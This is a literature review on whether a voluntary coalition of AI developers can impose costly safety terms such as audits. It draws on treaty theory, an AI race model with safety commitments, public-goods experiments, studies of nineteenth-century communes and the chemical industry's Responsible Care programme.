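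Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested for this conflict in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, while more ratified treaties that offered assistance or a procedure for settling disputes. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification, which is encouraging for a coalition that wants audits. However, the study covers only treaties that governments concluded, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. Countries may also accept an enforcement clause because they don't expect anyone to use it.

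The conflict between depth and wide membership may also ease with time. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it affects initial trade agreements among several countries but not follow-up agreements. Their reason is that members of large groups start out wanting different things. Downs and colleagues themselves said they did not know whether governments had to choose between depth and wide membership. Their claim that deep agreements need stronger enforcement is better supported.

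### Promises that depend on others

A *minimum-participation clause* suspends a coalition's obligations until enough members have joined. In the six-developer example with a cost of 7, a developer acting alone loses 4, and two acting together lose 1 each. A clause set at three members lets the first two sign without risking these losses.

A clause requiring all six developers to join would work even better if they believed it would be enforced. Each would sign, because it would get 11 if everyone joined and 0 otherwise. But if one held out, the other five could still gain 8 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the holdout would get 15. A developer that expects this won't sign. When the measure costs 16, the clause is believable, because five developers would lose by going ahead. A clause requiring everyone is therefore least believable when full membership would achieve the most.

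Such a clause also gives every developer a veto, including one that would rather race. It affects only the decision to join, unless the obligations lapse when membership falls below the minimum.

Penalties on outsiders can make a clause more effective. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, threatened trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. Barrett explains that with such penalties, joining becomes worthwhile once enough others have joined. Suppose each member of the developers' coalition refuses to do business with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 1.5 per member. With three members, an outsider now gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and would get 5 by joining. The fourth developer therefore joins, which increases the penalty on the remaining two, and they join as well. A clause set at three members would be enough to start this process.

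But the members must be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett thinks the Montreal restrictions were credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. An AI developer might be reluctant to give up a profitable customer, and a joint boycott would add to existing antitrust worries about cooperation between laboratories. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) suggested dividing a difficult problem into separate but linked agreements, one for each greenhouse gas or group of gases. A coalition could similarly make incident sharing and joint testing separate commitments, so that a developer that refused one might still accept the other.

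A minimum-participation clause is one kind of conditional promise, in which a developer agrees to take care only if others do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes an extreme version that game theorists have studied, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing what to do. One program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. In the two-developer example from the start of the report, both developers could submit this program and get 3 each. If one instead submitted a program that hurried, the other's program would hurry too and both would get 1, so neither gains by switching, even if they play only once.

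This depends on each player seeing exactly what the other has committed to do. According to the same paper, players usually have only partial access to one another. For example, they might be able to query a deployed model but not see its parameters. A company's promise to take care if its rivals do is even harder to inspect, because its managers can change their minds.

### Voluntary agreements in an AI race

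*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds conditional promises to a model of an AI race. In each round, two competing teams each develop either safely or unsafely. Safe development costs 1 and moves a team forward one step. Unsafe development is free and, in the main example, moves it 1.5 steps. The first team to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, and teams that finish together share it. But a team that has developed unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

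The teams also earn a little from the market each round, but this is negligible next to the prize. Two safe teams take 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 a round. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and would average 75 a round without disasters. An unsafe team racing a safe one averages 150, and the safe team gets nothing. The next table includes the risk of disaster.

| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one |
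|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

Han and colleagues divide the possible races into three regions by level of risk. When the risk is below 33 per cent, the teams do better if both develop unsafely, and they choose to do so. When it is above 78 per cent, they do better if both develop safely, and they choose that. Between these levels, they would do better if both were safe, but they tend towards unsafe development.

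Teams need an agreement only in the middle region. Up to a risk of 67 per cent in that region, a team gains by being unsafe even if its rival is safe, as in the 60 per cent row, so a promise needs a penalty behind it. Between 67 and 78 per cent, a team would choose to be safe if it were sure its rival would be too, so a believable promise could be enough.

Before the race, the teams can agree to develop safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both teams accept it, and committing has a cost in each round. A team that breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment, but a team that never agreed can develop unsafely without penalty. Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

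| Strategy | Before the race | If there is an agreement | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing committer | Accepts | Safe, and punishes a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| Non-punishing committer | Accepts | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Fake committer | Accepts | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | Refuses | None possible | Unsafe |
| Unconditionally safe team | Refuses | None possible | Safe |

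At a risk of 60 per cent, two punishing committers get 50 each, minus the cost of committing. An open risk-taker that meets a punishing committer gets only 30, because the committer also develops unsafely without an agreement. Committing is therefore worthwhile as long as it costs less than 20 a round. The unconditionally safe team has no such protection, so a risk-taker that meets it gets 60.

Two strategies exploit agreements. The fake committer signs in order to race against a safe partner, and gets a payoff of 60 if nobody punishes it. The non-punishing committer keeps its promise but leaves punishment to others. If too many teams do this, fake committers can flourish.

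When the partner punishes a cheat, the outcome depends on how much speed the partner loses by doing so. In one case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher can still win. In another, both lose a full unit of speed, which brings the punisher to a standstill, and fake committers sometimes survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing and the partner loses nothing.

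To see which strategies last, Han and colleagues simulated 100 teams that tend to copy successful ones. Open risk-takers prevail at low risk, committers who punish prevail in the lower part of the middle region, and unconditionally safe teams prevail at higher risk. By comparison, punishing all unsafe development, whether or not a team has promised to avoid it, also suppresses it at low risk, where teams in the model benefit from it. This is the "over-regulation" in the paper's title.

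But that benefit excludes harm to anyone else. If each disaster harmed the public by as much as an unsafe team stood to win when both teams were unsafe, the low-risk region would end at 17 per cent instead of 33. Between those figures, voluntary agreements would let developers take risks that benefited them but did more harm than good overall.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews related models in which one player proposes a deal and pays to arrange it. In these models, cooperation is strongest when the proposer insists on sharing that cost and players who break the deal owe enough compensation. For a coalition, this would mean dividing the cost of joint testing among its members and agreeing in advance on what a member owes if it breaks its commitment.

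### Hidden breaches and other assumptions

In the race model, a partner or institution always sees a breach and can always slow the cheat down. Barrett makes a similar assumption when he argues that a penalty that deters countries from leaving a treaty should also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. But a member that hides its breach can behave like an outsider and still enjoy the benefits of membership.

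Suppose that the coalition catches only some cheats, and that those it catches early lose the race. If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, an undetected cheat gets 60 and an honest member 50, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches one in six. If the risk is 35 per cent, an undetected cheat gets 97.5, and the chance of being caught must be about one in two to deter cheating. Developers decide using their own estimates of the risk, so one that thinks a disaster is unlikely needs closer watching than one that shares its rivals' fears.

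If the coalition catches every cheat but can only fine them, the fine must be the same share of their winnings, a sixth in the first case and about half in the second. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one penalty and legal contracts as a way to enforce agreements, neither of which would necessarily slow a company's research.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that violations are hard to detect because developers can train models in secret, and people may not agree on which abilities are dangerous until a model has them. The paper mainly discusses agreements between countries, where no higher authority can send in inspectors. A voluntary coalition can require members to admit inspectors, but it then has to persuade developers to accept that requirement.

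The model also has only two teams. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more, but leave agreements among larger groups to future work. The number of teams could matter because the victim of a breach is the only one that can punish it when there are two, while in a group of six each victim would prefer that another take on the burden of punishing. Barrett's problem of renegotiation also arises in the larger group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a related race game to more than two companies, with language models making the decisions. The language models behaved more extremely than people, so they may be poor substitutes for the managers of real companies.

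The model's teams also don't change course during a race, except to punish. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race by pairing participants and setting the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to their main prediction, participants chose no more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one, and people who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds for companies, the member that is losing is the most likely to break an agreement, and a single breach could set off others.

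Finally, the model assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and lists joint red-teaming and shared evaluation platforms among the arrangements that could favour cooperation. If the runner-up kept a quarter of the prize, an unsafe team racing a safe one at a risk of 60 per cent would get 45 instead of 60. It would get 50 if both were safe, so it would have no reason to cheat a partner it trusted. The review also mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits with society. In this model, giving away a fixed fraction of the prize would reduce the 60 and the 50 in the same proportion, so cheating would still yield more.

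## Laboratory experiments on costly membership

Most laboratory experiments on costly membership are versions of the *public-goods game*. Each member of a small group receives some money and privately decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone gives generously, but each member earns more by giving less. When people play repeatedly with no other rules, they usually give a moderate amount at first and less as the game goes on.

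### Choosing a costly group

Aimone and colleagues built the sacrifice model into a game of this kind. They recruited 120 students at George Mason University, put them in groups of four and gave each of them ten tokens. A token in the common pot paid 0.40 experimental dollars to every member, or 1.60 in total. A token that a student kept paid 1 in the ordinary game, but in the sacrifice game students chose a lower return, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The researchers grouped the four students who chose the highest returns, then the next four, and so on. Each group's return on kept tokens was the average of its members' choices, and nobody received the money lost through the lower return. Two experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, and students earned about $23 on average for two and a half hours.

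In the first sacrifice game, 51 of the 120 students chose a costly group by asking for a return below 0.95. To classify the students, the researchers had each of them fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Just under half were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others did. About a quarter were free-riders, who gave little or nothing whatever the others did. Only 16 per cent of the free-riders chose a costly group, compared with about half of the conditional cooperators. Free-riders therefore made up 9 per cent of the costly groups and 41 per cent of the rest.

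Those percentages could exaggerate the sorting. Keeping tokens earns more in a low-cost group, so some students may have looked like free-riders only because of the group they were in. But half of the students had first played the ordinary game, in which everyone got the same return from keeping tokens. None of the 12 who behaved as free-riders in that game later chose a costly group, compared with 56 per cent of the 25 conditional cooperators.

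Members of the costliest groups also gave far more. To separate selection from the effect of the lower private return, Aimone and colleagues ran three more sessions in which they randomly assigned 40 students to groups with a return of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.95. Any difference in giving between these groups should come from the return itself. The table shows how many of their ten tokens students gave on average.

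| Return on a kept token | First game, chosen groups | First game, random groups | Second game, chosen groups | Second game, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.55 to 0.65) | 7.00 | 4.06 | 7.25 | 4.38 |
| Medium (0.70 to 0.90) | 3.59 | 2.67 | 2.96 | 4.17 |
| High (0.95) | 1.92 | 4.50 | 1.40 | 1.83 |

Students who chose the costliest groups gave about three tokens more than students the researchers had placed in similar groups, and the difference was statistically significant in both games. This is good evidence of a selection effect, but the evidence on incentives is weaker. In the first game, random groups with a low private return gave slightly less than those with a high one. They gave more than twice as much in the second game, perhaps because students had learned how the game worked, but each of these averages comes from only three or four groups.

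The numbers in the table are from an October 2010 version of the paper. A later summary, *Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013), reported that members gave about 85 per cent of their money in the most costly groups, 35 per cent in moderately costly ones and 15 per cent in the least costly. The pattern is the same as in the table, but the figure for the most costly groups is higher.

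The published abstract also reports that sacrifice increased members' welfare, but this seems to depend on whether they chose it. At the first-game averages and a return of 0.60, members of costly groups formed by choice earned about 13.0 experimental dollars, compared with 10.7 in the cheapest groups. With random assignment, members of costly groups earned less than members of cheap ones, 10.1 compared with 12.4. A coalition that imposed a purely wasteful burden on its existing members might therefore leave them worse off, even if the same burden would have worked well as a condition of entry.

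Sorting also hurt the groups that the cooperators left behind. In the first game, students in low-cost groups gave 4.50 tokens under random assignment but only 1.92 when students could choose their group. Across all groups, average giving was about 3.0 tokens with choice and 3.8 with random assignment. This comparison is loose because the random sessions put a larger share of students in costly groups, but the experiment gives no evidence that sorting raised overall giving. Overall giving didn't matter to the cooperators, who kept the benefits within their own group, but its equivalent would matter to a safety coalition if the danger came from developers outside it.

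### How high the cost should be

*Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (Lang, Chvaja and colleagues, 2022) compared a high cost of membership with a low one. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They first sorted 372 students at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic into cooperators, selfish players and a "tempted" type, who cooperate unless the gain from free-riding is large. Each student then chose between two groups for a later five-round game. The researchers told students that members of both groups should give as much as possible. One group was free to join, while members of the other had to throw away part of their money before every round to show that they meant to contribute. The researchers decided at random whether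 a student would lose 15 or 2.5 per cent by choosing the costly group.

| Type of student | Chance of choosing the costly group at 15% | Chance at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish | 32% | 61% |

The higher cost deterred selfish students more than cooperators, as the screening theory predicts, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Selfish students were also more likely to call the 15 per cent cost wasteful when they explained their choice. But the higher cost also kept out 43 per cent of the cooperators, whom the group wanted as members.

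About a week later, 284 of the students played for real money in groups of four. Each received 40 Czech crowns a round, and the researchers doubled whatever the students put into the pot. Members of the group with the 15 per cent cost were the least likely to give nothing, at 6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among students who had turned that group down. But members earned about the same as those students, because the cost cancelled out the gains from extra cooperation. If everyone gave all 40 crowns, a member would earn 80 crowns a round with no cost, 78 with the low cost and 68 with the high one. The group with the 2.5 per cent cost earned the most, roughly a tenth more than any of the others.

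Lang and colleagues suggest that a high cost might work better if members paid it only once, like an initiation. They also think a repeated cost may be worthwhile where a single free-rider could ruin everything, as in combat. Which case is closer to a coalition of AI developers depends on how much damage one careless member can do. A coalition that shares warnings about attacks on its models can tolerate a few members that contribute little. But if it shares dangerous details of its models' weaknesses, even one untrustworthy member could be too many, and a high cost may be justified even though it drives away some careful developers.

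### Moving, expelling and punishing

In both of these experiments, students had to stay in their group until the game ended. Other experiments let people move, which is closer to a coalition that developers can leave. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and Jiménez (2014), in *Identities, selection, and contributions in a public-goods game*, describe an early example, in which Ehrhart and Keser placed nine people in three groups. After learning the size and average contribution of every group, anyone could pay a fixed fee to switch groups or start a new one. Cooperative people kept leaving to get away from free-riders, and the free-riders kept following them. The people who moved away were often those who wanted more cooperation, so high turnover in this game wasn't a sign that the demands were too hard.

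The groups in that experiment had no control over who joined. Charness and Yang later gave nine people the power to leave a group, exclude members or merge with another group. Contributions were also worth more in larger groups, so players had a reason to join one and stay. They contributed over 90 per cent of their money. The design doesn't isolate the effect of exclusion, because the players had all of these powers at once.

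Expulsion had a similar effect in an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005). Members could vote to send someone to a separate group whose members were given less money, and contributions rose to nearly everything they had. Members risked losing the company of people who contributed. This is the laboratory version of a coalition's threat to cut a developer off from its club goods, and it worked on existing members.

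In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had participants choose each round between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group whose members couldn't. Most participants avoided the group with punishment at first. By the end, almost everyone had joined it and was contributing heavily, while cooperation in the other group had collapsed. Developers that refuse a strict coalition today might therefore join later if they can see that its members are doing better, as participants in the experiment could within minutes.

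*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) summarises a 2009 study by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl in which players sometimes voluntarily set up a sanctioning institution. They contributed more when they did, but were less likely to set one up when some players tried to free-ride on the rest. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes higher contributions under threat of punishment as a robust laboratory result, but reports that groups will also punish people into following a wasteful rule. A coalition with strong penalties might therefore enforce a useless audit as effectively as a useful one.

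### Coalitions that set their own terms

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's own experiment comes closest to the question of whether strict terms cost a coalition members. It involved 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten that stayed together for ten rounds. In every round, a student who contributed *q* units paid *q*² and received 10 for each unit that anyone in the group contributed, including those outside the coalition:

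payoff = 10 × (everyone's contributions) − *q*²

A student who cares only about their own payoff should contribute 5, because each further unit costs them more than the 10 it earns them. The ten students together would do best if each contributed 50, which would give each of them 2,500 instead of the 475 they get when everyone contributes 5.

In three of the five treatments, students began every round by deciding whether to join a coalition. Outsiders could then contribute whatever they liked. What members owed depended on the treatment:

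- Under *full terms*, they had to contribute the amount that was best for the members as a group. This was 5 units for each member of the coalition, so three members contributed 15 each.
- Under *half terms*, they had to contribute half of that.
- Under *member-set terms*, each member proposed a minimum after learning how many had joined. The lowest proposal became binding on all of them, though anyone could contribute more.

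A fourth treatment had no coalition. In the fifth, all ten students had to accept the lowest proposal, so participation wasn't voluntary.

The theory of stable coalitions predicts three members under full terms and six under half terms. Six members at half terms would also contribute 15 each, which would raise the group's total from 80 to 110. By this reasoning, a coalition should ask less of each member so that more will join.

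| Treatment | Average members, out of 10 | Average contribution, all students | Average contribution, last five rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | None | 12.3 | 8.9 | 905 |
| Full terms | 3.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 959 |
| Half terms | 3.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 727 |
| Member-set terms | 5.1 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 1,060 |
| Everyone bound by the lowest proposal | 10, by design | 22.1 | 27.5 | 1,419 |

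When the experimenters halved the coalition's demands, it stayed about the same size, but its members contributed less. The total provided fell by 30 per cent, to below the level that students reached with no coalition. So when the experimenters set the terms, stricter terms did not reduce membership. The full demands also did little good at first. Over all ten rounds, students contributed as much without a coalition, though in the last five rounds the coalition was slightly ahead because contributions without one had dropped.

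Letting members set the terms increased the coalition to five and raised the total by 22 per cent compared with full terms. Dannenberg and colleagues think joining felt less risky because members could see how many others had joined before committing to anything, and because a member who disliked the likely terms could propose a low minimum and bind everyone to it. In effect, joining required little up front. Members still contributed 83 per cent of what full terms would have required, although larger coalitions tended to choose lower minimums.

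When members set the terms, students were slightly less likely to join a round if the minimum had been high in the previous one. In the study's statistical model, a typical member had about a 76 per cent chance of joining again after a minimum of half of full terms, and 72 per cent after a minimum equal to full terms. Because members chose the minimums themselves, groups with high minimums may have differed in other ways from groups with low ones.

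The same kind of calculation, at average values, gives a student who had belonged to the coalition in one round about a 62 per cent chance of joining again in the next under full terms, 61 per cent under half terms and 71 per cent under member-set terms. Students who had stayed out joined in the next round only 19 to 27 per cent of the time. This difference isn't evidence that membership itself kept students in the coalition, since people who like to cooperate would keep joining anyway.

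Despite these gains, the published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), stresses that coalitions with voluntary membership achieve less than an arrangement that binds everyone. When all ten students had to take part, they contributed 50% more than they did with a voluntary coalition whose members set its terms, and their contributions rose over time instead of falling. A related experiment, *Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games* (Dannenberg, 2012), compared coalitions that set their terms by unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority. The voting rule changed how much members committed to contribute but had no significant effect on overall welfare.

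### Selection, holding and exit

The experiments differ in whether people could leave and in what leaving cost them, and this limits what each can say about retention.

| Experiment | Could members leave? | What leaving cost | What it shows about selection or holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimone and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Strong evidence of selection, some evidence that incentives raise contributions |
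| Lang and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Selection, with many cooperators also deterred |
| Ehrhart and Keser | Yes | The same fee for every move | Free-riders follow cooperators when entry is open |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | Only by expulsion | A place among contributors | The threat improves compliance by existing members |
| Gürerk and colleagues | Yes, every round | Nothing | Punishment can attract and keep members once they see it work |
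| Dannenberg and colleagues | Yes, every round | Nothing | Softer imposed terms don't attract members, but a say in the terms does |

The evidence that costly membership selects who joins is much better than the evidence that it keeps members in. Experiments on expulsion come closest to showing the second effect, but they show that members contribute more when they could lose their place, which is compliance. To test whether a forfeit keeps members in, researchers would need to let people join a coalition first and only then randomly choose who would lose a deposit by leaving. Since both groups would have joined on the same terms, any difference in how many stayed would be due to the deposit. Ehrhart and Keser charged people for moving, but everyone paid the same fee, so their experiment can't show whether a higher fee would have kept more people in place.

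### From students to companies

These experiments show that demanding rules can work even for people who don't share a faith or enjoy sacrifice, which the evidence from strict religious groups left in doubt. The students in Virginia were strangers with no common cause, but a costly group still attracted cooperators and put off free-riders. The small number of players isn't a serious problem, because a coalition of leading AI developers would also have about four to ten members.

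The stakes are a bigger difference between these experiments and a coalition of AI developers. Suppose four students in the Magdeburg experiment belong to a coalition on full terms. Each gets 700. If one leaves, the other three lower their contributions as the terms require, and the leaver gets 775. The extra 75 was worth €0.75 at the experiment's exchange rate, and the researchers paid out only one of the ten rounds, chosen at random, so leaving was worth an average of 7.5 cents. Many people would give that up to feel they had behaved decently, but a company might not give up a lead worth billions of dollars for the same reason. On the other hand, a company has lawyers and planners to work out what it would lose in the long run, while a student has a minute or two to decide. We can't learn from small-stakes experiments which consideration would matter more.

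Selection worked on students because many of them were willing to give if others did. It's less clear that companies have such stable dispositions, since a new chief executive can change a developer's attitude to safety.

The students in most of these games were also equals, while AI developers differ greatly in money and computing power. Charness and colleagues let eight people form groups of up to four, and in some sessions gave half of them twice as much money as the rest. The richer players sought each other out, even when a team exercise beforehand had given them ties to poorer ones. If developers behaved similarly, the largest might form a strict club among themselves and leave out smaller companies that were willing to meet its terms. Dannenberg and colleagues expect unequal members to find it harder to agree on a common minimum.

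Perhaps most importantly, members of the Magdeburg coalition couldn't cheat, because the rules bound them to their contributions. In a 2008 experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, which Dannenberg and colleagues describe, members could break their commitments and paid for an outside enforcer to stop one another from doing so. Theory predicted that paid enforcement would help, but average contributions fell. Members of an AI coalition that relies on audits would have far more to hide, and they would have to pay for enforcement in much the same way.

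## Statistical studies of communes and industry programmes

The stakes in communes and industry programmes are far higher than in the laboratory, because members of a commune may risk their homes and savings, and a chemical company may have to rebuild a plant. But these groups chose their own rules, so researchers can only try to adjust for the other differences between them.

### Costly rules in nineteenth-century communes

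A commune fails if too few members do their share of the work, so communes are a natural place to look for the benefits of strict rules. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used historical records to count the costly requirements that 83 nineteenth-century American communes placed on their members, such as food taboos, fasts, and limits on possessions, marriage and contact with outsiders. They then compared each commune's total with the number of years it lasted.

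*The Origin and Evolution of Religious Prosociality* (Norenzayan and Shariff, 2008) summarises Sosis and Bressler's results. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many costly requirements as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, and the number of requirements explained over a third of the variation in their lifespans. The link remained after Sosis and Bressler controlled for population, income and founding date. Among secular communes, the number of requirements didn't predict survival.

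This difference matters for AI developers because a coalition of companies is a secular group. If costly rules hold a group together only when its members consider them sacred, the religious communes are no guide to what an AI coalition should demand of its members.

One explanation for the difference, from the sociologists Stark and Bainbridge, is that members of a religious commune expect their main reward in the afterlife and so can't be disappointed with it yet. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and may leave if they don't get one. Members of a religious commune also have a doctrine for deciding who should lead. Sosis (2004), in *The Adaptive Value of Religious Ritual*, emphasised that believers don't weigh the costs and benefits of a sacred rule, while members of a secular group can always ask what a rule is for. On this account, an audit might work better than a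 dress code in a secular group because it has a practical purpose, but members would keep asking whether it found enough to justify the expense.

The difference might also be partly statistical. In an older study of 143 communes by Stephan and Stephan, 63 per cent of religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of secular ones. If nearly all secular communes collapse early, their lifespans vary too little for strict rules to explain much. Longevity could also explain the link among religious communes, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and leaves more records in which historians can find them.

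### Joining fees in modern communes

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, examined a later period and paid more attention to other explanations. They took 550 communes, nearly all small, from a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000, using a newer directory, newsletters, phone listings and a postal survey. They established what had happened to 454 of them, of which 85 had disbanded, a failure rate of 19 per cent. They left the other 96 out of the analysis. If all of those had disbanded too, the failure rate would have been 33 per cent.

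The directory recorded three features that might deter free-riders: a joining fee, compulsory income sharing and a rural location, which makes it harder to keep an ordinary job. The last column of the table shows how each feature changed the odds of survival after Bader and colleagues controlled for the other two and for the commune's size, age, leadership and shared meals. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

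| Feature | Survived, with the feature | Survived, without it | Change in odds, other factors equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining fee | 88.2% | 82.6% | 2.0, not significant |
| Income sharing | 83.1% | 84.0% | 0.4, not significant |
| Rural location | 85.8% | 81.4% | 2.1, not significant |
| Religious path | 86.0% | 77.6% | 1.5, not significant |
| Commune owns all its land | 90.1% | 81.8% | 2.5, significant |

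Larger and older communes were also significantly more likely to survive. The religious communes had an advantage in the raw figures, partly because they were about three and a half years older on average. Bader and colleagues conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival.

This is weaker evidence against joining fees than it first appears. Only 233 communes had complete records, and most of those survived, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Its best estimate is that a fee doubled the odds of survival. The directory recorded only whether a commune charged a fee, so a token payment counted the same as a member's life savings. In theory, a fee that members can't recover should affect only who joins.

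Income sharing is closer to an ongoing obligation, and there is no sign that it helped communes last. Hugh Gardner's 1978 study found that it shortened their lives. Yet *The Success of American Communes* reports that Gardner also combined several demands on members, including time, money, abstinence and renunciation of the outside world, into an index of commitment, and that the more successful communes scored higher on it. Perhaps some costly demands help and others do harm, in which case simply counting them would be misleading.

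These studies measure whether the commune survived, not whether its members stayed. A commune can last fifty years while most of its members leave within two. Benjamin Zablocki did study individual departures. As Bader and colleagues recount, he asked commune members whom they loved, and those whom others named more often were less likely to leave. How often a member was named was the strongest single predictor of leaving that he found. Companies have no obvious equivalent, although the staff who run a joint programme may form ties that make their employers slower to quit.

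### Responsible Care without audits or penalties

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public tended to blame the whole industry. The trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could arguably satisfy by using less office paper. Every year, members assessed their own progress and the chief executive signed the result. The programme did not require an outside check, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

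King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. This avoids treating a company as careless simply because it is large or makes something dirty to produce.

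Large companies, chemical specialists and companies with familiar names were more likely to belong. (King and Lenox measured familiarity by asking business students which companies they recognised.) These companies had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry. But the programme also tended to select for dirtier companies, the opposite of the desired effect. Members tended to have dirtier plants than similar non-members and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. A company with a bad record could use its membership to show critics or a court that it followed accepted practice.

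Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in their yearly improvement relative to similar plants was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.4. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts was about 11 percentage points higher than in earlier years, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher.

Some of this gap may reflect the kinds of companies that joined. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time, a test that depends on the firms that joined or left after 1990. Those firms' performance didn't change significantly when their membership did. So King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would make them look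 dirtier than they were. Non-members may have improved partly because Responsible Care drew critics' attention to them.

The number of members in the sample grew from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996, so the programme didn't shrink under its easy terms. King and Lenox found that the companies that joined and those that left were both much like the existing members, with no sign that clean companies were leaving to escape dirty ones. But they didn't report what share of the original members remained, and they had no stricter period for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether tougher terms would have driven companies out.

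### When the association began to press its members

Responsible Care became more demanding in the second half of the 1990s, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for members to adopt every practice, and decided to give a board committee the names of companies that were behind. Board members and staff then contacted those companies. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on it. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

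Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association said it had expelled nobody. If the reports are right, even fairly gentle demands led some members to leave. Those that resigned may have been the ones doing least, in which case their departure lowered the programme's retention but made the remaining group more credible. Nash does not say how many companies resigned, so the size of the effect is unknown.

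An optional outside review had existed since 1994. A consultant assembled a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to interview a company's staff. The team checked only whether the company had a system in place. For example, it would look for a documented plan for transport accidents but not evaluate whether the plan worked. An AI evaluator would be doing a similar job if they confirmed that a developer had a procedure for dangerous test results without seeing any results.

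The association later made outside verification compulsory. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's representative, Terry Yosie, answered Lenox's research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme checked by third parties. King believes the research contributed to the reforms. He wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called the programme's move to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" and described the chemical industry as ahead of other manufacturers.

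Later research supports King and Lenox's findings on pollution but is more favourable about safety. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied over 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. To deal with selection, they used factors that influenced a company's decision to join but, they argued, did not otherwise affect its pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which covered nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2005, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by over two-thirds.

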